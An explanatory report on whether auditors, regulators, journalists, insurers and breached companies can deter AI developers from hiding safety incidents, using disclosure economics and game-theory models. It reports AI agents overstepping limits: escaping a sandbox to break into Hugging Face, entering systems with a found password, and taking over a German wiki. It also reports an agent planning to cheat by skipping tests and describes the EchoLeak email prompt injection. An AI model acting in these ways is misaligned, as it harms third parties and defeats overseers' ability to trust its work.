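# Can Outside Pressure Deter AI Developers from Concealing Safety Incidents?

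## What counts as hiding an AI safety incident, and who can apply outside pressure?

AI companies test and run their own systems, and they keep the records of what those systems do. When a system causes harm or accesses something without permission, the company that built it is usually the first to find out, and for a while it may be the only one that knows.

Suppose a developer discovers that, during a test, some of its AI agents used a password they found online to get into another company's computers. The agents did no obvious damage, the other company has noticed nothing, and the only full record is on the developer's own servers. The developer can tell the other company and the public, keep quiet, or keep quiet and also take steps to make sure nobody finds out. Auditors, regulators, journalists, researchers and campaigners would all like it to speak up. The question is whether they can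 make silence the worse choice for the developer when it holds nearly all the evidence.

### Agents, logs and internal evaluations

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that accomplishes tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Many current agents are language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser or a place to write and run code. Unlike a chatbot, whose answers a person has to act on, an agent acts on its own, so its mistakes can affect other people's computers before anyone has checked its work.

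An agent's activity log is the record of its work. A complete log includes the agent's instructions, the web pages and files it read, the tools it used and their results, its outputs, and the time of each step. It also includes the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. This text can be very explicit. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But the chain of thought can also mislead, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

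EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how much depends on the log. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, the public advisories left open whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and finding out would require the logs.

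Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An investigator who arrives three months after an incident may therefore find no log, even if nobody did anything improper. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the companies whose tools an agent uses can also log its activity. So can the owner of any system it enters, although that log would normally show the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

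An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model, often before release. Evaluations of hacking ability usually take place in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from the developer's other systems, and the developer may switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities. OpenAI was running tests of this kind in July 2026 when its agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Users don't see the outputs of internal evaluations, so they can't report problems, and there may be no public version of the model for outsiders to test. Unless something escapes the sandbox, the developer's records are the only evidence of what happened.

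### Safety incidents and near misses

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorized limits in a way that could have caused harm. An incident that caused no harm is a near miss, such as when the agents entered another company's computers but broke nothing.

Sources disagree on whether an event must cause harm to count as an AI incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which sets out terms that regulators in different countries could share, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and calls potentially harmful ones "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The earlier definition in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also includes potential harm, covering undesired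 or unexpected behavior that "causes or could cause harm".

The wider definition is better for studying concealment because most of the incidents that could be concealed are probably near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate they give is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratios are similar for AI, but near misses are the easiest incidents to conceal because they leave no injured party to complain.

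How a company classifies an event also matters. In 2026, OpenAI said nothing about agents that had turned a German wiki into their own message board until Reuters reported it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It was a safety incident as defined above, because the agents had gone outside their limits on somebody else's website, though a security team may reasonably classify it differently.

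### Not noticing, not reporting and hiding

An incident can stay secret without anyone deciding to hide it, if the developer does not notice it. Suppose a company runs ten thousand agents overnight on coding exercises, and one of them uses a password it finds to read files on a university's server. The whole episode is in a log that no person or program checks.

Now suppose an engineer at that company finds the entry and tells a manager. They tighten the agents' permissions, conclude that the university lost nothing, and don't report the incident. This is non-disclosure, which means knowing of an incident and not reporting it, whether or not a law required a report. It does not require bad faith. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI describing its own past disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI also said it had often waited until it could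 combine several cases into one report.

Concealment means not disclosing an incident and also taking a step that keeps others from learning of it. If the university notices strange traffic and writes to the company, the company would be concealing the incident if it told its staff to search only the following week's logs and then replied that it had found no sign of a problem. Giving a misleading answer or destroying a record would also count. The car industry provides a real example. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator investigated possible defects, manufacturers denied that the defects existed and answered requests for information in misleading and confusing language. One of them later issued a recall over the same issues the regulator had identified.

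Some cases are harder to classify than these examples. If a company deletes a log on day 30 under a standing schedule, the deletion is routine. If its managers know what is in the log and let the schedule run, that is much closer to concealment, though the deletion looks the same from outside. It can also be hard to say whether "the company knew", because different people in a large organization know different parts of what happened. Before the Hugging Face breach, responders at OpenAI had already linked suspicious network activity to a hacking evaluation and to an improvised message board among the agents, but according to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what that meant.

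The distinction matters because deterrence works on decisions, by attaching a penalty to one option so that somebody picks another. Non-disclosure and concealment are both decisions, and outsiders can try to deter either one. A developer that has not noticed an incident has no such decision to make, so threats cannot get it to report the incident.

Pressure can still work earlier, by affecting how hard the developer looks for incidents. If an outsider's discovery would hurt the company's finances or reputation whether or not it knew about the incident, the company has a reason to search its own logs first. But if the company gets into trouble only for knowingly staying silent, it can reduce its exposure by checking fewer logs, and the threat then discourages it from looking.

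### Why a developer might keep quiet

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that an organization that reports an incident suffers the drawbacks, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the report benefits. A company that publishes ten incidents can look more dangerous than a rival that had thirty and published none. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) added that the problem gets worse when a developer cannot trust its competitors to share their incidents too.

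Disclosing an incident can harm a developer in some obvious ways. An admission gives a victim's lawyers evidence to use. Business customers who let the developer's agents into their files may switch to another provider. A report to a regulator can bring a fine or strengthen the case for a new law. Wei and Heim treat fear of penalties as a design problem, because a voluntary system will collect few reports if it asks companies to report to the agency that might fine them. US aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its best-known voluntary reporting system.

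A full account of an incident can also help rivals, because explaining why a model misbehaved may mean explaining how the company trained it. To limit this, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of training only with governments. Records of incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

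A company may also withhold details for security reasons. An incident often involves a flaw in somebody's software, and describing the flaw before the owner has fixed it shows attackers how to exploit it. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, it put off sharing further details of the vulnerabilities. In the first days, a company may also not know what happened or whose systems its agents touched, so an early statement can be wrong.

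Several of these reasons are legitimate, but each justifies only limited secrecy. A company can withhold technical details for security until a repair is ready. To protect users' privacy, it can remove personal information from a published log and give investigators a more complete version, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. It can limit who sees details that would reveal trade secrets. If it is unsure what happened, it can send a short first notice and correct it later, which is roughly what Wei and Heim propose for severe incidents. None of these reasons justifies failing to tell the owner of a system that the agents entered, who needs to change the passwords. Fear of lawsuits, lost customers or regulation explains silence but doesn't excuse it, since those are the ways other people respond to a failure once they know about it. The complaint about quieter rivals is fair, but it supports requiring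 every company to report.

Of the legitimate reasons, doubt is the easiest to stretch. In September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face breach would have been treated as a complex case. OpenAI announced that breach two days after it detected suspicious activity, so the lack of a deadline does not have to mean delay. But without a deadline, outsiders have no date after which they can call the company late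 in the cases they would most want to hear about.

### Who can apply pressure, and with what

Outsiders differ in how much they can see and in what they can do about it.

| Outside party | What it can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Invited auditors | Internal logs, documents and staff, as far as the developer allows | A critical finding, if the terms let them publish it |
| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, and whatever else they have power to demand | Fines, orders, recalls |
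| Legislators | Answers to letters, testimony at hearings | Public embarrassment, new laws |
| Outside investigators (researchers, journalists) | Released products, public traces, sources inside the company | Publicity |
| Advocacy groups | Mostly what others have published | Campaigns, complaints, lobbying |
| Insurers and customers | What the developer discloses to win the contract | Higher premiums, refused cover, lost sales |
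| Owners of affected systems | Their own server logs | A public announcement, a lawsuit |

Outsiders with good access to a developer rarely have much power over it. Invited auditors, who examine a developer from inside, have the most access and the least power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that they typically work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 neither of the top two levels was feasible. The best existing practice reached level one, where an auditor can catch honest mistakes but a company trying to conceal something has a good chance of steering the audit.

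Auditors also depend on developers to invite them back. In an interview for *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that access for groups like METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Avin and colleagues argue that auditing builds trust only if failing an audit has meaningful consequences, and someone other than the auditor generally has to impose those.

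Regulators can apply outside pressure, though much of their information comes from the companies. Legislators have less immediate leverage. A hearing is harder to ignore than a letter, which a developer can decline to answer. In September 2026, Representative Pat Ryan said publicly that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face breach.

Outside investigators don't need anyone's permission, and they have achieved more than their limited access would suggest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes findings by regulators, academics, journalists, law firms and civil society groups that led to successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or redesign of deployed algorithms. In one case, the US government's standards institute had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic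 groups. It began measuring them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

That record comes mostly from systems already in use, whose effects outsiders could observe or test. Outsiders can't do the same with internal evaluations, so they have to wait for an agent to leave a trace somewhere public, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki, or for an employee to talk.

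Advocacy groups seldom find the evidence, but they can keep people from forgetting it. After the wiki story broke, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that it showed the limits of voluntary disclosure and that lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover such events.

Insurers and large customers could in principle demand more information than any campaigner, because they can refuse to do business with a developer that doesn't answer their questions. So far this has been proposed more than practiced. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements in their purchasing rules and to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They also note that insurers have been asking regulators to settle whether policies may exclude such risks. An insurer that excludes them has little reason to ask what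 a developer's AI agents have been doing.

The owner of the affected system is easy to overlook. In the case at the start, the company whose computers the agents entered may have its own record of their access, which it can read without asking the developer. It is much less certain that the company will recognize them as AI agents and work out whose they are.

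## How can the threat of exposure work when the developer holds the evidence?

A developer that knows about a safety incident can disclose it and face fairly predictable consequences, or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Outsiders can encourage disclosure by making discovery more likely or increasing the penalty that follows. Simple arithmetic shows how much of each they need, but it may no longer hold once the developer spends money on hiding the incident.

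### The basic calculation

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs the developer an amount D in bad publicity, lost customers, legal claims and staff time. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, the developer still pays D, because the news is now public, plus an extra amount S for having kept quiet. S might include a fine and the lasting distrust of regulators and customers. If p is the detection probability, silence costs p × (D + S) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

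p > D / (D + S)

With D at $20 million and S at $60 million, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%. If the developer puts its chance of exposure at 10%, silence costs it $8 million on average, $12 million less than disclosure. At 30%, silence costs $24 million on average, so disclosure is cheaper.

The same formula gives the penalty that outsiders need for any chance of exposure. With D still at $20 million, S must be more than $180 million if the chance of exposure is 10%. At 5% the figure is $380 million, and at 1% it is almost $2 billion.

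Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p, so an investigator the company has never heard of doesn't deter it. p also has to cover every step from someone noticing the incident to someone penalizing the developer, because a discovery that no one acts on does the company no harm.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If Y is the income from the offense, f the punishment in money terms and U the value a person puts on money, the offense is worth

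p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral person, this equals Y − pf. The "income" of a developer that stays silent is the D it avoids paying, and its punishment is D + S, which gives the threshold above.

Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine (p × f), the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If the same reasoning held for AI, outsiders who can seldom detect an incident could compensate with a large enough fine.

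This may not work. Becker mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, and a company can't pay more than it has. Becker's analysis also implies that, for people who like risk, raising p is a stronger deterrent than raising f by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. Becker quotes a judge's view that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and early estimates for seven American felonies were mostly consistent with this. But those felonies were crimes such as burglary and car theft, and frontier developers may have a different attitude to risk from the people who commit them.

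### Why three watchers may be no better than one

Suppose an invited auditor, a journalist and the owner of an affected website each have a 10% chance of discovering an incident. None of them reaches the 25% threshold alone. If one watcher's failure doesn't affect the others' chances, the probability that all three miss the incident is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that at least one finds it, which is just enough to make disclosure the better choice for the developer.

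Now suppose all three rely on the developer's logs. The auditor reads the logs, the journalist has a source who has read them, and the website owner has asked the developer to search them. If the relevant entry is missing, all three miss the incident. In the worst case, they detect only the same incidents, so the probability that at least one of them detects a given incident is still 10%.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Say there is a one-in-five chance that the log is complete and reaches outsiders, and that each watcher who sees it has an even chance of spotting the problem. Each watcher alone still has a 10% chance. Three together have a 17.5% chance, and a hundred would have about 20%, because adding watchers doesn't help when the log is incomplete or never reaches them. In this example, hiring more auditors can't raise the chance of detection to the threshold, but adding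 another source of evidence might.

Counting watchers can therefore mislead us about how closely anyone is watching. A newspaper story, a senator's letter quoting the story and a campaign group's petition quoting the letter all come from one discovery. The letter and the petition may well raise S, but they don't change p.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists independent research and disclosures by AI firms, by companies that agents had breached, and by government evaluators as ways the incidents of 2026 came to light. Breached companies are an important source because they have their own records, which don't disappear when a developer's do.

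### When silence amounts to an admission

So far the developer has paid for silence only when somebody caught it. Under some conditions silence is costly even if nobody investigates.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it may as well state the true number.

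Economists call this process unraveling, and it would work the same way for AI incidents. In a simple example, every developer is known to keep an incident file, and the worst event in each file has a severity from 0 to 10, with every score equally common. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 5. Developers with scores below 5 are better off publishing, so they do. The average among the silent developers is now 7.5, which gives those with a 5, 6 or 7 a reason to publish. That raises the average to 9, so those with an 8 publish, and the process continues until outsiders can infer that any developer still silent has a 10.

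Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything withheld is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything relevant.

If AI incidents worked like this, a law against lying would be enough. Grossman asked what a duty to disclose adds once lying is illegal. It adds very little where buyers can easily check the facts and know that the seller has them.

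Milgrom acknowledged that his result requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. If a developer published ten accurate incident reports, readers could confirm every detail and still not know whether it had left out an eleventh incident.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that publishes "selected" incidents gives its readers good reason to assume that the incidents it left out are at least as bad as the worst one it published.

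### Why silence usually proves much less

Unraveling breaks down when outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the case where investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Some managers with bad news then stay silent because they can pass for managers with no news, so only part of the information comes out.

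Suppose there are 100 developers, of which 30 have had a serious incident. Ten of those disclose it and 20 keep quiet. The other 70 are silent because nothing happened. An outsider looking at the 90 silent companies should put the chance that any one of them is hiding something at 20/90, or 22%. In general, if h is the share of developers that had an incident and w the share of those that withhold it, the chance is

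hw / (1 − h + hw)

The 70 clean companies want to set themselves apart but can't. A company can prove that an incident happened by publishing the log, but to prove that none happened, it would have to show that its logs are complete and that someone trustworthy has reviewed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that no feasible audit could rule out significant deception, so nobody could yet certify that these companies had no incidents.

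If customers and regulators react in proportion to the 22% suspicion, each silent company loses 22% of D, or about $4.4 million in the earlier example. That makes silence slightly less attractive and lowers the detection threshold from 25% to about 21%. The 70 clean companies each lose the same $4.4 million, which is a good reason not to treat silence alone as proof of guilt.

The result changes a lot if outsiders learn that incidents are common. Suppose 90 of the 100 developers had an incident and 60 of those are silent. Then 60 of the 70 silent companies (86%) are hiding something, and suspicion alone costs each of them about $17 million. A 5% chance of detection would now be enough to make disclosure cheaper than silence. That threshold would rise as more companies came forward, because the remaining silent ones would face less suspicion. Still, credible counts of how often incidents happen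 can push a developer to disclose, even if they include no information about that developer.

A leak can also prompt disclosure. Jung and Kwon describe managers who speak up after investors learn bad news from another source, to show that the truth is less bad than investors fear. Their late disclosure also reveals that they had been withholding information. An AI developer could be in the same position if a journalist published an incomplete account of an incident and the full log was less alarming than what readers imagined.

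*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models how penalties affect a seller's decision to disclose information. If the seller says nothing, a fact finder, perhaps a reporter or an auditor, uncovers withheld information with probability q. The seller then pays the buyer damages equal to the overpayment multiplied by a number β. Over a wide range of values, larger damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, so they will pay more for a silent seller's goods, which makes silence more profitable.

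The effect lasts as long as q × β is below 1 and the seller keeps the original payment. When q × β is above 1, sellers with bad news prefer to disclose it. This threshold is equivalent to the one at the start of the section. If the overpayment is D and the damages are D + S, then β is (D + S)/D, and q × β is greater than 1 exactly when q is greater than D/(D + S). With the earlier numbers, β is 4, so q again has to be more than 25%.

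This suggests some caution about relying on customer compensation in the case of AI. Damages too small to change the developer's choice could still reassure customers enough to make its silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government shouldn't have this effect, because customers don't expect to receive any of it.

### Spending money to stay hidden

The calculation so far treats p as set by outsiders. A developer can also spend money to reduce p, which turns non-disclosure into concealment.

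Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added offenders' spending on avoiding detection to Becker's model and found that the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006) wrote in *Detection Avoidance*, "The greater the penalty, that is, the more imperative the cover-up." In Sanchirico's example, an offender facing a $1 million sanction considers spending $100,000 to avoid detection. Each percentage point off the chance of being caught is worth $10,000, so the spending covers its cost if it lowers that chance by at least ten points. If the sanction doubled, five points would be enough.

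The same logic can push a developer from silence into concealment. Suppose the detection probability is 12% and the developer could cut it to 7% by spending $5 million. Disclosure still costs $20 million. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, as the penalty S rises.

| Penalty S | Disclose | Stay silent | Conceal | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 9.6 | 10.6 | Stay silent |
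| 180 | 20 | 24 | 19 | Conceal |
| 280 | 20 | 36 | 26 | Disclose |

When the penalty S is $60 million, the developer stays silent and doesn't bother to hide anything. At $180 million, silence alone becomes too risky, so the developer actively conceals the incident. Disclosure becomes the cheapest choice only when S exceeds roughly $194 million. Raising the fine from $60 million to $180 million would therefore make things worse, because the incident would still be secret and the evidence would be harder to find.

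Sanchirico argues that punishing the cover-up as well gives the offender a reason to hide the cover-up, and then to hide the hiding. In principle, raising the penalty for each further layer would solve this, but investigators can hardly tell the layers apart, and actual penalties fall instead. Sanchirico calculated that under the US federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a typical first offender would get about 18 months for obstructing justice, another six for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and nothing more for any further layers.

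Some ways of avoiding detection are also impossible to punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of never creating an incriminating record. It finds that when the law can punish only some of the ways offenders avoid detection, doing so doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall or deter the original offense.

In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach questions the claim that sanctions should generally stay below the maximum when offenders can avoid detection. Tabbach also points out that avoidance costs the offender money, so it can partly replace punishments that cost society more, such as prison. That argument is less persuasive for AI incidents, because money spent hiding a breach does not help the owner of the breached system.

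Sanchirico's preferred remedy is to make avoidance less productive, as a steel vault does for bank robbery, so that each dollar spent on concealment reduces p by less. Making concealment more expensive is different, because an offender may respond by spending more. In the middle row of the table, if the $5 million step lowered the detection probability by one point instead of five, concealment would cost $27 million on average, and the developer would disclose without anyone having to raise the fine or prove a cover-up.

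### Making sure that a record exists

A duty to keep records requires a developer to create certain logs and hold them for a fixed period. Without such a duty, routine deletion is usually lawful. The US Supreme Court observed in its 2005 ruling on the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that a manager does nothing wrong in ordinary circumstances by telling staff to follow a valid document retention policy. An AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days can rely on the same reasoning. GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

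In the model, such a duty raises p for every watcher who depends on the developer's logs. In the example where logs reached outsiders only one time in five, raising that to four times in five would increase three watchers' combined chance of exposing the developer from 17.5% to 70%. Outsiders would also know that the law requires a log of every internal evaluation, so asking for it would be much like asking how many apples are in the box, and a refusal to answer would look much worse.

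Some illicit activity inside organizations depends on recordkeeping. Jennings (2024) argues that policies that inhibit the creation of records can prevent such activity, while policies that encourage organizations to retain records help investigators detect it later. Jennings considers the two kinds of policy complementary, even though one reduces records and the other preserves them. For AI agents, the case for retention looks stronger, because agents can misbehave whether or not logs are kept, and even an honest developer can't work out what went wrong without them.

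A duty needs a penalty to enforce it, and penalties for missing records are practical because an inspector can check whether a log exists without knowing that there was an incident. In the $180 million row of the table, concealment costs $19 million and disclosure costs $20 million. Suppose concealment would leave a gap in a legally required record, an inspection has a 30% chance of finding the gap, and the penalty is $10 million. That raises the average cost of concealment by $3 million, to $22 million, which makes disclosure the cheapest choice. Sanchirico's objection applies here too, since the developer now has a reason to disguise the gap. The objection is weaker if the required records follow a fixed format and an inspector can see at once what is missing.

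### Treating a missing record as evidence

Courts can also draw an adverse inference from missing evidence, which means they assume it would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Milgrom's skeptical buyer reasons similarly about what a seller withholds.

Sanchirico describes a case in which an investor sued Morgan Stanley for aiding a fraud and the bank stonewalled requests for evidence. The judge first shifted the burden of proof, so that the bank had to show it had not helped the fraud. When the obstruction continued, the judge told the jury to take the bank's involvement as given and decide only whether the fraud had influenced and harmed the investor. Sanchirico calls the case atypical because courts rarely punish anything short of egregious stonewalling.

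Even when courts use this power freely, an adverse inference only raises the chance that the party will pay for the original wrong. It adds no separate penalty. In Sanchirico's example, the sanction is $500,000 and the inference raises the chance of paying it from 50% to 90%, which adds 40% of $500,000, or $200,000, to the expected sanction. This added amount is always less than the full sanction. If losing a record lowers a developer's chance of liability by more than the inference raises it, the developer still benefits from losing the record.

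US federal courts have also narrowed the inference for electronic records, such as AI logs. According to *Rule 37(e) (2015)*, several federal appeals courts used to accept that negligently destroying evidence could be enough to justify the inference. The amended rule took effect in December 2015, and Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*, explains that severe measures such as adverse inferences now require a specific intent to deprive the other side of the information. Someone suing an AI developer over a log that disappeared on day 30 would have to show why the company let it disappear, which is what an outsider is least able to see.

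The narrower rule does protect honest companies that lose data by accident, but how much protection they need depends on whether they were supposed to have a record. In the example of 100 developers, assuming that all 90 silent companies are hiding an incident would be wrong for 70 of them. Suppose instead that the law requires a log, and that logs are missing at 15 of the 20 companies hiding an incident but at only five of the 70 clean ones. Then 75% of the silent companies with missing logs are hiding an incident. Adverse inference therefore works much better when companies also have a duty to keep records.

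Customers and insurers don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover when a developer can't produce its logs, without having to prove why they are missing. But insurers and courts both have to ask for the logs first, so an adverse inference doesn't help when nobody suspects an incident.

### Logs that reveal changes

A complete log is of limited use if the developer can edit it afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible. In one common design, each entry has a short digital fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outside body, that body can later check whether the log still matches, without having to hold the private data in it.

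This mostly reduces the productivity of concealment. The chance that somebody reads the log stays the same, but altering it no longer reliably reduces p, because the alteration is itself evidence. The fingerprints can't show that an entry was accurate or complete when the system wrote it, so outsiders also need rules on what the log must contain. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended in 2020 that standards bodies work with universities and industry on requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. The paper aimed to let people check developers' claims, but warned that such checks alone would not ensure responsible development.

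### Evidence outside the developer's control

Agent attribution means working out which AI agent took an action and who was running it. If the owner of a breached website has a 30% chance of noticing the agents and then a one-in-three chance of tracing them to the right developer, the developer's risk of exposure is 10%. If better attribution raised the chance of tracing them to 90%, the risk would be 27%, which is above the original threshold even without help from an auditor or journalist.

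The Hugging Face breach became public in two stages. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. GovAI's recommendations include more reliable attribution.

Unlike the other remedies, copies of evidence held by third parties, such as a website's server log or a tool provider's record of an agent's requests, give outsiders a source that is independent of the developer's logs. If the developer's own records carry a 12% chance of exposure and a website's records carry an independent 15% chance, the combined chance is about 25%, right at the threshold. More importantly, the combined chance can't fall below 15% however much the developer spends on concealing its own records, because that spending doesn't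 change what the website has.

A floor also makes it easier to set a penalty, because lawmakers can work from a detection probability that the developer can't lower. They avoid the problem shown in the table, where a larger penalty led to more concealment. With p at 15% and D at $20 million, any S above about $113 million makes silence the worse choice, even if the developer's own logs provide no evidence.

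Third parties hold copies of the evidence only where agents have touched somebody else's system. When an incident stays inside a sandbox, no such copy exists, and detection depends on the developer's records and the people who have seen them. Sanchirico suggests that investigators exploit how hard it is for people to keep a false story consistent and to maintain an agreement to hide something. Developers can't count on every employee to stay quiet, even when the logs stay within the company.

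## What do game-theory models of AI oversight predict?

The disclosure threshold applies to one developer with a fixed chance of being found out. In practice that chance depends on other people. A newspaper has to decide that an investigation is worth its cost, customers have to care about the findings, and regulators have to enforce their rules. In several game-theory models, these parties respond to one another. The five main models come from overlapping teams that all include The Anh Han of Teesside University, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

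The models use evolutionary game theory, which follows populations whose members copy the strategies that pay best. If developers that cut corners earn more than their rivals, others imitate them. If users who check reviews do better than users who don't, more people check reviews. Nobody has to be fully rational or well informed. When y is the share of developers whose products are safe, a standard form of the equation is

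rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × (payoff of safe − payoff of unsafe)

In these models, safe practices spread among developers while they bring greater benefits than careless ones, and decline when they don't. Because users and those monitoring developers adjust their behavior at the same time, the mix of behaviors in each group may settle or keep cycling.

### Can the press alone make safety pay?

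*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models an industry with no regulator. A developer earns b each time a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it c. Users lose more from an unsafe product than they gain from a safe one, and they can't tell the two apart. They can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow free media that judge developers correctly half the time, or pay for reliable media that judge a developer correctly with probability q.

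| User's strategy | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | b − c | b |
| Refuse everything | −c | 0 |
| Follow free media | 0.5b − c | 0.5b |
| Follow reliable media | qb − c | (1 − q)b |

In the first three rows the unsafe developer earns exactly c more, because those users treat both kinds of developer alike. Only users of reliable media can make safety pay. If everyone follows reliable media, safety is the better choice when qb − c > (1 − q)b, which rearranges to

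(2q − 1)b > c

If q is 0.9 and b is 0.4, then (2q − 1)b is 0.32, so the cost of safety, c, must be below 0.32. If only a share m of users follow reliable media, the condition becomes m(2q − 1)b > c. With c at 0.1, more than about 31% of users must follow reliable media.

In the simulations, safe development and adoption could survive as long as safety cost less than about 0.25 and reliable media cost users less than about 0.35. The safety limit is lower than 0.32, presumably because at any time some users are not following reliable media. Costlier investigations also have to be more accurate.

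Even within those limits, the share of safe developers rises and falls. When nearly all developers are safe, users who pay for reliable media learn little they wouldn't have guessed, so they stop paying and adopt every product. Careless developers then prosper, users get hurt, and reliable media become worth paying for again. In one of the paper's runs, users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for reliable media. Adopting every product then becomes the better choice once about 88% of developers are safe.

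Users also stop following reliable media when fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, because they then do better by refusing AI altogether. Developers without customers gain nothing from being safe, and users have no reason to return while developers remain unsafe. The outcome therefore depends on how many developers are safe at the start. In two runs with otherwise identical settings, a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% ended up with unsafe products that nobody used.

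Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% of them ended in this collapse. That percentage gives every possible starting mixture equal weight, so it isn't a forecast. The population could escape the collapse in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, where some players occasionally switched strategy at random.

The model includes only harm to the person using the product. A patient misled by a health chatbot fits it well, but the Hugging Face breach doesn't, because the victim wasn't the customer. If a developer's customers don't mind that its agents broke into someone else's computers, the developer will lose few sales when a newspaper reports it.

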